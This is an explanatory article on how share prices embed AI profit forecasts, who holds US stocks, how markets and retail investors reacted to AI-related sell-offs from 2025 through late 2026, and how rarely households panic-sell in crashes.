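# How investors and households respond to a sharp market fall tied to AI expectations

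## What is a market shock from AI expectations, and who is exposed to it?

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. An AI-expectations shock is a sharp fall in share prices caused by investors lowering their expectations of how much companies will earn from building or using artificial intelligence. These companies include the chip designer Nvidia, big owners of data centres such as Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, and many other firms whose shares rose because investors thought AI would lift their sales or cut their costs.

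Many of the people with money at stake never chose an AI share themselves. American workers mostly save for retirement in accounts that hold broad share funds. Those funds usually own the largest companies in proportion to their market value, so they now hold a lot of AI shares. The value of those shares depends on expectations about AI, as does the AI build-out (the investment in data centres, chips and power supply for AI). Those expectations came under strain in October 2026. The Newsweek reporter Carbonaro (2026) recorded in *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, lost nearly 12 percent between 6 October and 20 November.

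### How a share price contains a forecast

Take a company that pays its owners a dividend, a yearly cash payment on each share. If investors expect the dividend to grow at a steady rate for ever, the share is worth

price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth)

The required return is the yearly return investors demand for holding this share instead of something safer. Finance textbooks name the formula after the economist Myron Gordon. It comes from adding up all future dividends, after discounting each one for the time until it is paid. With dividend D, required return r and growth rate g, the sum is D/(1+r) + D(1+g)/(1+r)² + D(1+g)²/(1+r)³ and so on. Each term is (1+g)/(1+r) times the one before it, so the series adds up to D/(r − g) as long as g is less than r.

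Suppose investors require a 7 percent annual return on a share and expect its dividend to grow 5 percent a year. The gap is 2 percentage points, so the share is priced at 50 times next year's dividend. If they lower their growth forecast to 4.5 percent, the gap widens to 2.5 points and the price falls to 40 times the dividend. The share loses 20 percent of its value even though today's profits haven't changed.

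A cut in expected growth lowers a share's price more when investors had expected faster growth. Had they expected growth of only 2 percent, the share would have cost 20 times the dividend, and the same half-point cut would have taken it to about 18 times, a loss of 9 percent.

Investors don't expect Nvidia to grow at one steady rate for ever. In a slightly more realistic example, the dividend grows by 20 percent a year for ten years and by 3 percent a year after that, and investors again require a 7 percent return. The share is then worth about 84 times next year's dividend. If investors decide that the boom will last eight years instead of ten, the figure drops to about 65, a fall of 22 percent, even though they expect the same dividends as before for the next eight years. So if a company reports excellent results for years after its shares crash, that doesn't show the crash was a mistake.

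The denominator also includes the return investors require. If they keep their growth forecast at 5 percent but raise their required return from 7 to 7.5 percent, the price again falls from 50 to 40 times the dividend. Required returns go up when interest rates rise or investors become more nervous. Nobody can tell from a price fall alone whether growth forecasts or required returns changed.

In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, a regional branch of the US central bank, worry mainly about investor nervousness. They note that the S&P 500's cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (the index divided by ten years of average profits, after inflation) had come close to levels last seen at the peak of the dot-com boom, the surge in internet shares that ended in 2000. In the formula, a high ratio usually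 means a narrow gap between required return and expected growth, so a small change in either can move prices a lot. But the ratio is a poor guide to when prices will fall. It was already high by historical standards through much of the 2010s, and shares kept rising.

### Stall, disappointment and displacement

At least three quite different events could make investors change their minds about AI, and people often run them together.

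The simplest shock is a stall, in which AI systems stop improving or improve much more slowly than investors had assumed. Expected growth then falls for the companies that build AI, for their suppliers, and for customers who had counted on better systems. Companies that AI had threatened might gain.

In a disappointment, the technology keeps improving but the profits don't follow. Competition may push the price of AI services down towards their cost, which benefits customers rather than shareholders. Governments may restrict sales or delay releases. Lenders may charge more or pull back, which matters more if the build-out relies heavily on borrowing. Some of that borrowing is private credit, which means loans from funds and insurers rather than from banks or the public bond market. The official warnings of autumn 2026 mostly concern this kind of disappointment. Carbonaro cites two, neither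 of which depends on the technology failing. The International Monetary Fund warned in October that weaker AI investment or profitability could set off a fall in AI-related assets, and the European Central Bank pointed in November to high valuations and a growing reliance on debt.

The dot-com crash was largely a disappointment in this sense. Internet use kept growing from 2000 to 2002 while dot-com shares collapsed. Much of what enthusiasts had predicted about online shopping later came true, but too late to help people who had bought shares in companies that had already gone bankrupt.

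Displacement is unusual because shares fall when AI succeeds. A software company with steady customers might have expected growth of 4 percent a year and a required return of 7 percent, so its shares would cost about 33 times next year's dividend. If investors then conclude that its customers will soon use a general AI system to do the same work, and that the company will shrink by 2 percent a year, the price falls to about 11 times the dividend, a loss of two thirds. This can happen even though the company may well use AI itself.

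The effect of displacement on someone who owns the whole market is unclear. Gains at the companies building AI could offset losses elsewhere, but only to the extent that those companies keep the money as profit and the investor's fund holds their shares. If the savings go to customers, or to companies not listed on a stock exchange, the index can fall while the economy gets richer.

The fall in AI shares in late 2026 is not evidence that AI progress had stalled. AI systems kept improving through the autumn. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Some investors may have believed that progress was stalling, and such a belief can move prices even if it is mistaken.

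### Measuring a fall

A drawdown is the percentage fall of a price or index from its latest peak to the lowest point before it reaches a new peak. Its full depth is therefore unknown until the new peak, because the price could still fall further before then. By convention, a correction is a drawdown of at least 10 percent, and a bear market is one of at least 20 percent. By 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 was in a correction. Neither threshold is based on theory. Mitra and Rapach chose 25 percent as their threshold for "large" declines and acknowledged that no exact threshold exists.

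The table lists the major US crashes, measured by daily closing prices of the S&P 500 and its predecessor, without dividends or adjustment for inflation.

| Crash | Drawdown | Peak to low | Low back to old peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–32 | 86% | 33 months | 22 years |
| 1987 | 34% | 3 months | 20 months |
| 2000–02 | 49% | 31 months | 56 months |
| 2007–09 | 57% | 17 months | 49 months |
| 2020 | 34% | 1 month | 5 months |
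| 2022 | 25% | 9 months | 15 months |

Recovery takes a larger percentage rise than the fall. After a loss of 25 percent, prices must rise by 33 percent to regain their old peak. After a loss of 49 percent they must nearly double, and after 86 percent they must rise to about seven times their low. The 22 years for 1929 overstate the wait, because an investor who reinvested every dividend broke even much sooner. The recovery times in the last column vary widely, and depth explains only part of the variation. The falls of 1987 and 2020 were almost equally deep, but the recovery from 1987 took four times as long.

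Mitra and Rapach count five drawdowns of more than 25 percent since the middle of the 20th century. Daily prices give a higher count. The table lists five from 1987 onwards alone, and it leaves out the falls that ended in 1970 and 1974. The counts probably differ because Mitra and Rapach used monthly prices, which can make a quick plunge like that of 2020 look much shallower. Their dating of the 1970 low suggests this, since they place it in June, while the lowest daily close came in late May. When comparing crash statistics from different sources, it helps to check first how often each one samples prices.

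A retail investor is a person investing their own money, rather than a fund, bank or other institution. In a panic sale, an investor sells most of their shares within a short time during a fall, though the exact thresholds vary by study. Dip-buying means buying shares because their price has just fallen. A forced sale is one the seller has to make because of a loan, a risk limit or a client's withdrawal, whatever they believe about the price. Many forced sales result from leverage, which means investing with borrowed money or through contracts that multiply gains and losses.

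Households that neither buy nor sell stocks may still spend less after the market falls. Economists call the change in spending that follows a change in household wealth the wealth effect. They usually measure it as the number of cents by which yearly spending changes when stock wealth changes by one dollar. This spending response per dollar is technically called the marginal propensity to consume out of stock wealth.

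### Who owns the shares

In April 2026, 58 percent of American adults told the polling company Gallup that they owned stock, down from 62 percent a year earlier, according to The Motley Fool's *How many Americans own stock?*. Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* (2025) explains that the question covers individual shares as well as shares inside funds and retirement accounts.

That decline may be noise. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults that month, with a margin of error of 4 points either way, and last year's figure has its own margin of error. But the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances also found a decline. The survey runs every three years, and the latest round was published in October as *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reported that the share of families with stock in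 any form fell from 58 percent in 2022 to 56 percent in 2025. Only 19 percent owned individual shares outside a fund or managed account.

Stock ownership rises with income. In Gallup's combined surveys for 2024 and 2025, 87 percent of adults in households earning $100,000 or more owned stock, compared with 28 percent in households earning less than $50,000.

Stock wealth is much more concentrated than stock ownership. Among families that own individual shares, Beren puts the median holding at $30,000 and the average at $524,300, because a small number of portfolios are very large. Households between the 50th and 90th wealth percentiles held 11.6 percent of all household shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The poorer half of the country held 1.1 percent, according to a Federal Reserve series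 of the same name, which leaves about 87 percent for the richest tenth. The richest 1 percent alone hold half, according to The Motley Fool, which also uses Federal Reserve data.

If all share prices fell by 20 percent, the average loss would be about $700,000 for a household in the richest tenth, $24,000 for one in the next 40 percent, and under $1,800 for one in the poorer half. These estimates use the Motley Fool's totals and a count of roughly 134 million US households. The real loss for households in the middle would be larger, because the Federal Reserve counts workplace retirement accounts as pensions and leaves them out of these series.

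The portion held by the middle group, households between the 50th and 90th percentiles, has also shrunk. It rose during the dot-com crash, from 16.8 percent at the start of 2000 to 21.2 percent in the third quarter of 2002, and then began a long decline. Either the richest households owned more of what crashed, or they sold while the middle group kept buying, and the series can't separate the two. The Federal Reserve builds these figures by joining quarterly totals to a survey it runs only every three years, so small movements deserve little weight, though a rise that lasted more than two years is harder to dismiss.

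Stocks make up a larger part of household wealth now than they did at the dot-com peak. In Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn estimates that equities and mutual funds make up 31 percent of household net worth (assets minus debts), up from 26 percent in 2000. Other measures give different levels but also show a rise. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) puts stocks at a record 33 percent of total household assets at the end of 2025, up from about 27 percent in early 2000. Ehsan's *American Households Own More of the Stock Market Than at Any Time* (2026) puts them at 48.2 percent of financial assets, which exclude houses, in mid-2026, up from 38.7 percent in early 2000.

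Chinn's latest figures are estimates for the quarters up to September, so they come before the autumn fall. If household shares then lost 12 percent, as the S&P 500 did, and nothing else changed, the 31 percent would have dropped to about 28 percent by 20 November, still above the 2000 figure. But Chinn also finds that household shares had gained less in the current boom than in the run-up to 2000, a bit over 40 percent after inflation compared with 60 percent.

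Most people who own stock own it through retirement accounts. In Gallup's *Economy and Personal Finance* (2026) poll, 60 percent of adults had money in a workplace plan such as a 401(k) or in an individual retirement account. Among those not yet retired, 48 percent expected such an account to be a major source of income in retirement, while 27 percent of current retirees said it was one for them. A larger share of retirees, 62 percent, named Social Security, the state pension, whose payments don't depend on share prices. Future retirees therefore expect to rely on the market more than current retirees do.

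Older people nevertheless own most of the shares. The Motley Fool puts baby boomers' portion at 54 percent, and families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest age group in the Federal Reserve's survey, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). When people need the money matters as much as how much they have. A 35-year-old has time to wait for a recovery like the one after 2002, unlike someone who needs to draw on the account next year.

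Few of these savers choose individual companies. At one large provider of 401(k) plans, 63 percent of workers had all their savings in a target-date fund at the end of 2025, according to Ehsan. Such a fund holds shares and bonds in a preset mix that shifts towards bonds as the saver ages. Payroll deductions buy more of the fund every month, regardless of the saver's view of AI. These regular purchases help explain why households' direct share of the US stock market reached 42.1 percent in mid-2026, the highest since 1998, even though retail trading was shrinking that year.

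The share portion of a target-date fund, like an ordinary index fund, generally holds each company in proportion to its market value. In March 2026 Nvidia made up 7.58 percent of the SPDR S&P 500 ETF Trust, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, so a saver with $10,000 in that fund had $758 in one chip company. At that weight, the 47.5 percent fall in Nvidia's shares that Carbonaro recorded for the autumn would by itself have taken about 3.6 percent off the fund. The so-called Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up about a third of the index at the end of 2025. That share is only a rough gauge of exposure to AI, because Apple sells mostly phones and many power companies and equipment makers outside the seven owe their recent gains to data centres.

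Foreign investors, who held a little under a fifth of US shares in the mid-2020s, would also lose money. Many of them are savers in the same position as the American with a 401(k), because a fund that tracks the world's stock markets by value puts well over half its money into US companies. Unlike Americans, they also face currency risk. If the dollar falls along with the shares, a saver in Frankfurt or Tokyo loses money on the exchange rate as well.

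People who own no shares can also be exposed, through their jobs and homes. Most of the families under the greatest financial strain in the Federal Reserve's survey, those falling behind on their debts, don't have large portfolios, but a cut in hiring or construction would affect them. In San Francisco, where AI money has pushed up prices, Carbonaro puts the price of a typical home at $1.48 million in October, up 17.2 percent from a year earlier. Jake Krimmel, an economist at Realtor.com, told Newsweek that share prices and house prices don't usually move each other directly. When they fall together, he said, the cause is typically an outside force or a change in the job market.

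## How have investors responded to falls in AI shares so far?

AI shares have fallen sharply several times since the start of 2025, for different reasons. A cheap Chinese model set off the fall of January 2025, and investors blamed new AI products for the slump in software shares a year later. In both cases shares fell because AI had turned out cheaper or more useful than investors expected, which is nearly the opposite of a stall. The fall that began in October 2026 has no single agreed cause.

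### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on many tests of reasoning. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. Over the next weekend DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart. On Monday 27 January investors sold shares in the companies that supply AI data centres.

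Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value that day, or roughly $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. The Nasdaq Composite, which tracks shares on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, fell about 3 percent, and the S&P 500 fell about 1.5 percent. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, rose.

Investors who sold feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed far less computing. Others argued that people would find more uses for cheaper AI, which would increase demand for chips. Within weeks, the big buyers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta supported the second view by confirming or raising their spending plans.

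Individual investors bought Nvidia shares as the price fell on 27 January 2025. Vanda Research, a firm that estimates these investors' trades, put their net purchases that day (purchases minus sales) at $562 million, then a record. Every share sold has a buyer, so larger investors must have been net sellers. The shares rose about 9 percent the next day, but during the tariff scare of April 2025 they dropped to about $94, below their 27 January close of about $118. They didn't regain their pre-DeepSeek price until June.

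### Software shares, early 2026

The fall in software shares was the clearest case so far of displacement. On 30 January 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released add-ons that let its office assistant do specialised work, including reviewing contracts. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16 percent, and shares in many other software and data companies also fell steeply.

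The add-ons can explain only part of the decline, because the sector was already falling. Microsoft's shares had fallen 10 percent on 29 January after its quarterly results, and those of other large software companies fell with them. The add-ons probably gave investors a concrete reason to act on a fear they already had.

The wider market was little affected. The S&P 500 fell less than 1 percent on 3 February, and three days later the Dow closed above 50,000 for the first time. This is more consistent with investors expecting profits to shift between companies than with a loss of faith in AI. Losses were large for people who held mainly software shares but small for savers in broad index funds.

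Software shares were still fragile well into the autumn decline. They led the day's losses on 17 November 2026. Salesforce dropped more than 9 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Investors may again have feared that AI would displace software companies, or they may just have been selling anything connected with AI.

### The fall that began in October 2026

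The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October 2026, the day Nvidia's shares peaked. The trouble started among smaller companies. Early that month several data-centre businesses, including Firmus Grid of Australia and AirTrunk of Singapore, delayed or withdrew plans to list their shares, according to Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*. Investors moved into AI shares they thought safer, first chipmakers and then giants such as Amazon and Alphabet, and later sold those too.

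For a month, the losses were largely confined to a small part of the market. Closing prices imply that on 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 was only about 2 percent below its peak. But CoreWeave and Nebius, two "neoclouds" that buy AI chips and rent out access to them, had each lost at least half their value since 6 October, as Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported the following day.

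The first general sell-off came that day, 5 November. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, its worst day since the tariff announcement of April 2025, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to 11.9 percent below its record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the loss for the Nasdaq-100, an index of Nasdaq's largest non-financial companies, at roughly $2.3 trillion. Nvidia lost 9.3 percent and its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) 17.3 percent. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment for data centres, also fell. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2 to 4 percent each.

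By Friday 13 November the S&P 500 had made up about 60 percent of that one-day loss, but another slide had already begun. On 12 November Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, after reports that a suspected Chinese spy had targeted him. The S&P 500 then fell for seven trading days in a row. In the week ending 20 November it lost 8.6 percent and the Nasdaq Composite lost 10 percent, according to *美股收盘* (2026), a closing report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

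Nvidia published strong quarterly results that week, and Anthropic listed its shares on the stock exchange. Optimists had hoped these events would end the slide, but the selling continued. On Friday 20 November, Nvidia fell 14 percent on reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was examining its accounting. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 closed at 6,910, in a correction.

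Nvidia's board then brought Huang back. On Monday 23 November the company's shares rose 31.5 percent, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value, the largest one-day gain by any company, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent that day and recovered just over half of the previous week's loss.

The renewed fall of 25 November was smaller by the close than the day's headlines suggested. Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026), written with hours of trading left, reported that the Nasdaq Composite was down 3.8 percent and Nvidia 8.7 percent late that morning, on doubts about AI profits and a US proposal for new tariffs on 14 trading partners. Nvidia ended the day down 3.9 percent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026). The Dow had been down more than 1 percent but must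 have closed higher, because the German market report *Wall Street Schluss* (2026) noted that by 2 December it had risen on seven trading days in a row. The S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025 that week.

AI shares rose again on 1 December and fell on the 2nd, while health care shares did the reverse. On Friday 4 December, AI shares fell sharply. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported two pieces of bad news. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target for the quarter. Nvidia was also expected to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 percent and the S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent, to 7,297.

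Going into the weekend of 5 December, the S&P 500 was about 7 percent below its October peak and nearly 6 percent above its November low. The Nasdaq Composite was still about 12 percent below its record.

### Which explanation fits?

Investors have offered at least five explanations for the autumn fall, and most of them overlap with expectations about AI.

Limits on data centres are hardest to tell apart from those expectations, because companies can't earn money from data centres they can't build. After the elections, investors feared that a Democratic Congress and hostile local communities would slow construction. UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put about 30 percent of the US capacity planned for 2028 at risk, according to Reuters. The losses on 5 November fit this explanation, since shares in chipmakers, neoclouds and power suppliers fell much further than those of the giants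 with other businesses. The timing fits less well, because the Dow rose 3 percent on 4 November, when the broad result was already known. Chip and neocloud shares did fall on both days, so perhaps investors thought the result was good for most companies but bad for AI, and took a day to judge how much it would hurt AI companies.

Financing worries are nearly as hard to separate from expectations about AI, because lenders charge more when they expect less from AI, and higher borrowing costs in turn reduce what AI companies can earn. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default hit a record on 5 November, and borrowing costs rose even for Meta. The withdrawn listings of early October suggest that financing trouble came before the broad fall in shares, but they don't establish why investors had lost interest. In Institutional Investor, Brad Conger, chief investment officer at the advisory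 firm Hirtle & Co., pointed to the falling price of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. He said lower prices since June had made investors doubt that customers would pay enough to justify the spending.

Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December, but a fresh rise in rates does not appear to have driven the worst days. Government bond yields fell on those days, whereas a rise in rates should have pushed them up.

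| Day (2026) | S&P 500 | Nvidia | 10-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −4.4% | −9.3% | 4.90% to 4.84% |
| 20 November | −3.7% | −14.0% | 5.05% to 4.92% |
| 23 November | +4.7% | +31.5% | 4.92% to 4.93% |
| 4 December | −1.5% | −7.8% | 5.08% to 5.02% |

This doesn't rule out a role for interest rates. Frightened investors buy government bonds, which pushes yields down and could hide upward pressure on them. Rates had also been rising since late summer, and this had hurt neoclouds that rely on borrowed money for months. High rates probably made AI companies more fragile without causing the sudden drops.

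The resignation and accounting inquiry at Nvidia seem the easiest causes to isolate because they concern one company. Kawa (2026), in *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*, calculated that Nvidia accounted for 4 percentage points of the decline of more than 11 percent in a large S&P 500 fund. The fund's other holdings accounted for the remaining 7 points or so. The direct effect of the resignation and inquiry was less than 4 points, because part of Nvidia's fall must have had the same causes as the falls of its peers.

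The indirect effect could be larger. AMD, Micron and Broadcom each lost more than 10 percent on 20 November. If investors had thought the problem was limited to Nvidia, some of its rivals should have gained as customers looked elsewhere. When Huang returned, Intel rose 16 percent and Micron about 19 percent, though he runs neither company. Investors may have treated him as a spokesman for the whole industry, with valuable access to the US president, who claimed credit for the reinstatement. Alternatively, the market may have fallen so far that any good news would have set off a rebound. Associated Press' *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia’s CEO* (2026) reports that share futures were already up before the announcement, which gives the second explanation some support.

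A fifth possible explanation is that investors sold other AI shares to make room for Anthropic's new listing. Kawa doubted this because the week's two worst days came after Anthropic's shares had begun trading. Kawa couldn't attribute the week's fall to any particular event, unlike the falls in the worst weeks of 2018, 2020 and 2025. Kawa thought investors began to sell simply because prices were falling, after every event they had expected to end the slide failed to do so.

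The news of 4 December is different, because OpenAI's revenue measures what customers pay for AI. Shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15 percent at one point in Tokyo that day but ended down 7 percent. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributed part of the swing to a report of the missed targets. In New York, more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so a general fear of recession or higher rates is unlikely to explain the drop in AI shares.

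The evidence suggests that disappointment about profits mostly drove the fall, and that politics, borrowing costs and one company's scandal made it worse. The muted response to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, is the closest thing to a sign that AI progress had stalled, but it reflects what customers wanted more than what the model could do. Profits elsewhere were booming, with companies in the S&P 500 on course to report earnings per share for the summer nearly 33 percent higher than a year before. Investors may also have overreacted. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of the Wyoming Retirement System, told Institutional Investor that rental prices were rising even for old AI chips, a sign of strong demand.

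### What individual investors did

Individual investors surprised the people who track them by selling on 5 November. With less than an hour of trading left, they had sold a net $338 million of individual US shares, according to Vanda figures in International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026). That would have been their largest daily net sale since the pandemic crash of March 2020, when they sold a net $502 million on 17 March. They then bought more than $100 million in the final ten minutes and ended the day with net sales of $151 million.

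Individual investors' net sales of $151 million equal less than 0.01 percent of the value the Nasdaq-100 lost that day. They trade too little to have caused the rout by selling or stopped it by buying. Their trades are more useful as a sign of their mood and of who will bear the losses.

Retail investors made an exception to their caution for Nvidia, buying about $1.6 billion of its shares in three days, including $730 million on the Tuesday, according to Hedgeweek's *Retail investors pour $1.6bn into Nvidia despite AI selloff*. The days were probably 9 to 11 November, just before Huang resigned. If so, the buyers were responding to a lower price and didn't yet know the worst of the news. Hedgeweek took the figures from a news site, which had taken them from a market newsletter, so they are less trustworthy than Vanda's figures or a broker's own records.

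A fund that aims to return twice Nvidia's daily move also took in $401 million over the same three days. Because its target is daily, its return over a longer period can differ from twice the share's return. Nvidia fell 14.0 percent on 20 November and rose 31.5 percent on the next trading day, so a shareholder gained 13 percent over the two days. A fund that exactly doubled each move would have lost 28 percent and then gained 63 percent. Its total gain would have been 17 percent before fees, less than the 26 percent that would be double the shareholder's gain.

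Clients of Robinhood, an American app-based broker, switched from buying to selling within a day. On Thursday 19 November the S&P 500 fell 2 percent, according to an earlier *Wall Street Schluss* (2026) report, and Robinhood's clients made their second-largest net purchase of individual shares ever. On Friday the index fell a further 3.7 percent and they made their largest net sale of 2026. Kawa, who reported the purchase and the sale, took the switch as a sign that the week's losses had worn these investors down.

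Anthropic's listing could also explain the pattern, because its shares began trading on Thursday. Individuals who wanted the new shares would have added to Thursday's buying even if they had no interest in buying a dip, and those who sold after a quick gain would have added to Friday's selling. Kawa gave no breakdown by company. Robinhood owns Kawa's employer, Sherwood News, which says that it may not write about certain newly listed companies while legal restrictions apply. The change of mood may still have been real, but the two days are weaker evidence for it than the headline suggests.

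Robinhood's clients kept buying Nvidia even while they sold other shares. Their net purchases in the 17 trading days from the first report of the spy affair to 20 November were more than twice as large as in any earlier period of strong buying on the platform. Anyone who bought at Friday's close gained 31 percent on Monday, but those who had bought before the spy affair was reported still had a loss after the rebound.

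None of this describes American households in general. Robinhood's figures cover one broker, whose clients tend to be younger and trade more often than the typical shareholder. Vanda's estimates cover individual investors at many brokers, but the November totals leave out funds. A person who sold AMD and put the money into an S&P 500 index fund would count as a seller in both sets of figures. So neither set shows whether money flowed into or out of index funds, which matter far more to the average saver than single shares do. Research on earlier crashes gives a better idea of how many ordinary investors panic.

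### What retirement savers did

Many more people have workplace retirement accounts, but data on them arrive late. Fidelity, one of the largest providers, publishes quarterly figures. The latest, for July to September 2026, end just before the October peak, so they don't include savers' reactions to the autumn fall.

*Fidelity Q3 data* (Almazora, 2026) covers a summer in which AI shares had already swung widely. It reports that balances in 401(k) accounts dipped and savers largely stuck to their plans. The average balance in individual retirement accounts fell 1 percent to about $142,000, while accounts for staff of schools and non-profit organisations lost 2 percent. *Americans' 401(k) Balances Fall As Retirement Loans Rise* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that the same data also show more savers borrowing from their accounts. To pay out such a loan, the plan sells some of the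 saver's investments, which takes money out of the market. But people usually borrow because they need cash, so the increase is better evidence about household budgets than about fear of a crash.

The quarter of the software fall looks similar. LeValley (2026) reported in *How 401(k) Savers Just Triggered a Big Market Shift* that Fidelity's savers reached record contribution levels between January and March 2026. But a broad fund lost little in the software slump, so the period barely tested how savers react to large losses. Contributions are also automatic, so a saver who never checked the account would look the same in these figures as one who stayed calm. Data on how many people moved money from shares to bonds or cash after 5 November would be much more informative.

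### Did people who saw a bubble sell?

Professional investors had been talking for at least a year about an AI bubble, meaning prices far above what future profits could justify. In October 2025, 54 percent of the fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey said AI shares were in a bubble. By December, managers in the same survey held 3.3 percent of their portfolios in cash, the lowest level on record, so many of those who saw a bubble must have stayed invested.

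Staying invested isn't necessarily irrational. A fund manager who leaves a rising market too early falls behind competitors and may lose clients, whatever happens later. Leaving the market as a whole would also have been a mistake for at least the following year. The S&P 500 stood at around 6,650 in mid-October 2025, and even at its low on 20 November 2026 it closed about 4 percent higher. The warning looks more accurate for AI shares, which were the subject of the survey question. Nvidia traded at about $180 when the managers answered and closed at $125.53 on 20 November 2026. It had climbed to nearly $240 in between, so a manager who sold at once would have missed a gain of about a third before avoiding the loss.

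Options prices give a rough idea of what individual investors believed just before the fall. A call option gains value when a share rises and a put option when it falls, so the difference between their prices shows whether traders expect a rise or a fall. John Marshall of the firm Carrick Lane uses this difference to track short-term retail investors, and Kawa quoted the results. From mid-August to mid-October 2026, these investors were more optimistic than at almost any time in the past 13 years. By 20 November, their optimism had fallen to its 11th percentile, meaning it had been higher about 89 percent of the time.

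So retail traders were most confident around the peak and turned fearful near the low, at least in the options market. The heavy purchases of Nvidia shares seem to contradict this, but the people buying shares may not have been the ones buying put options, or some may have bought puts to insure their shares. Many large investors had not given up on AI even after the worst week. Conger thought that nothing fundamental had changed since October and that investors had expected too much.

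## Do ordinary investors panic and sell in a crash?

Very few ordinary investors panic and sell in a crash. In October 2008, the worst month of the financial crisis for shares, about three in a thousand households at a large American broker sold nearly everything they held, compared with about one in a thousand in an ordinary month. Many more people lose confidence in a crash than sell, and older and richer investors do a disproportionate amount of the extra selling.

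### How rare a panic sale is

Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, followed 298,556 households at one broker from January 2003 to December 2015, using month-end snapshots of every portfolio and records of every trade. They counted a panic sale when a household's portfolio lost at least 90 percent of its value in a month and the household's sales that month exceeded its purchases by at least 50 percent of the portfolio's starting value.

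Elkind and colleagues include a sales threshold because the 90 percent condition alone would also count households that did nothing while their shares collapsed. They set the threshold as low as 50 percent to avoid missing people who sold late. If a $100,000 portfolio drops to $75,000 before its owner sells everything, the sales come to only 75 percent of the opening value.

Over the 13 years, 26,852 households (9 percent) made a panic sale, and four in five did so only once. The table shows the ten months that Elkind and colleagues list as the highest for panic selling, with the change in the S&P 500 over each month.

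| Month | Event | Households making a panic sale | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Share and commodity sell-off | 0.142% | −3.1% |
| August 2007 | Credit crunch begins | 0.157% | +1.3% |
| January 2008 | None named | 0.216% | −6.1% |
| July 2008 | Trouble at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 0.143% | −1.0% |
| September 2008 | Lehman Brothers fails | 0.225% | −9.1% |
| October 2008 | US bank rescue | 0.309% | −16.9% |
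| March 2009 | Market reaches its low | 0.203% | +8.5% |
| May 2010 | Flash crash | 0.209% | −8.2% |
| August 2011 | European debt crisis | 0.172% | −5.7% |
| August 2015 | Chinese share crash | 0.133% | −6.3% |

In October 2008, 710 of 229,703 active households made a panic sale. About 230 would have done so at the usual rate, so the extra sellers numbered about 480, or one in every 480 households. If the list is complete, no more than about 1.3 percent of households made a panic sale in the seven months from September 2008 to March 2009. During that period, the S&P 500 fell as much as 47 percent below its level at the end of August.

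The 9 percent total is a poor measure of panic. Only 4,455 of the 36,374 panic sales, about 12 percent, happened in the ten months in the table. Most of the others happened when the market was not in serious trouble, and many of those sellers presumably needed the money for a house or a divorce. Elkind and colleagues couldn't observe motives, and they reserve the word "freakout" for sales in the crisis months. The rise in panic sales above the usual rate is probably the best guide to how many people sell their shares because a crash frightens them.

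That rise may be too low, because the sample includes only accounts still open at the end of 2015. It leaves out households that sold everything in 2008 and closed their accounts, and nobody knows how many did. But even if the true figure for October 2008 was double the recorded one, more than 99 percent of households did not sell out that month.

Elkind and colleagues counted a household as back in the market once its portfolio had reached half its former value and it had bought back at least half of what it had sold. By the end of 2015, 30.9 percent of panic sales had not been followed by a return. Elkind and colleagues describe these investors as never returning, but that is too strong because some had sold only months before the records end. Of those who did return, 58.5 percent did so within five months.

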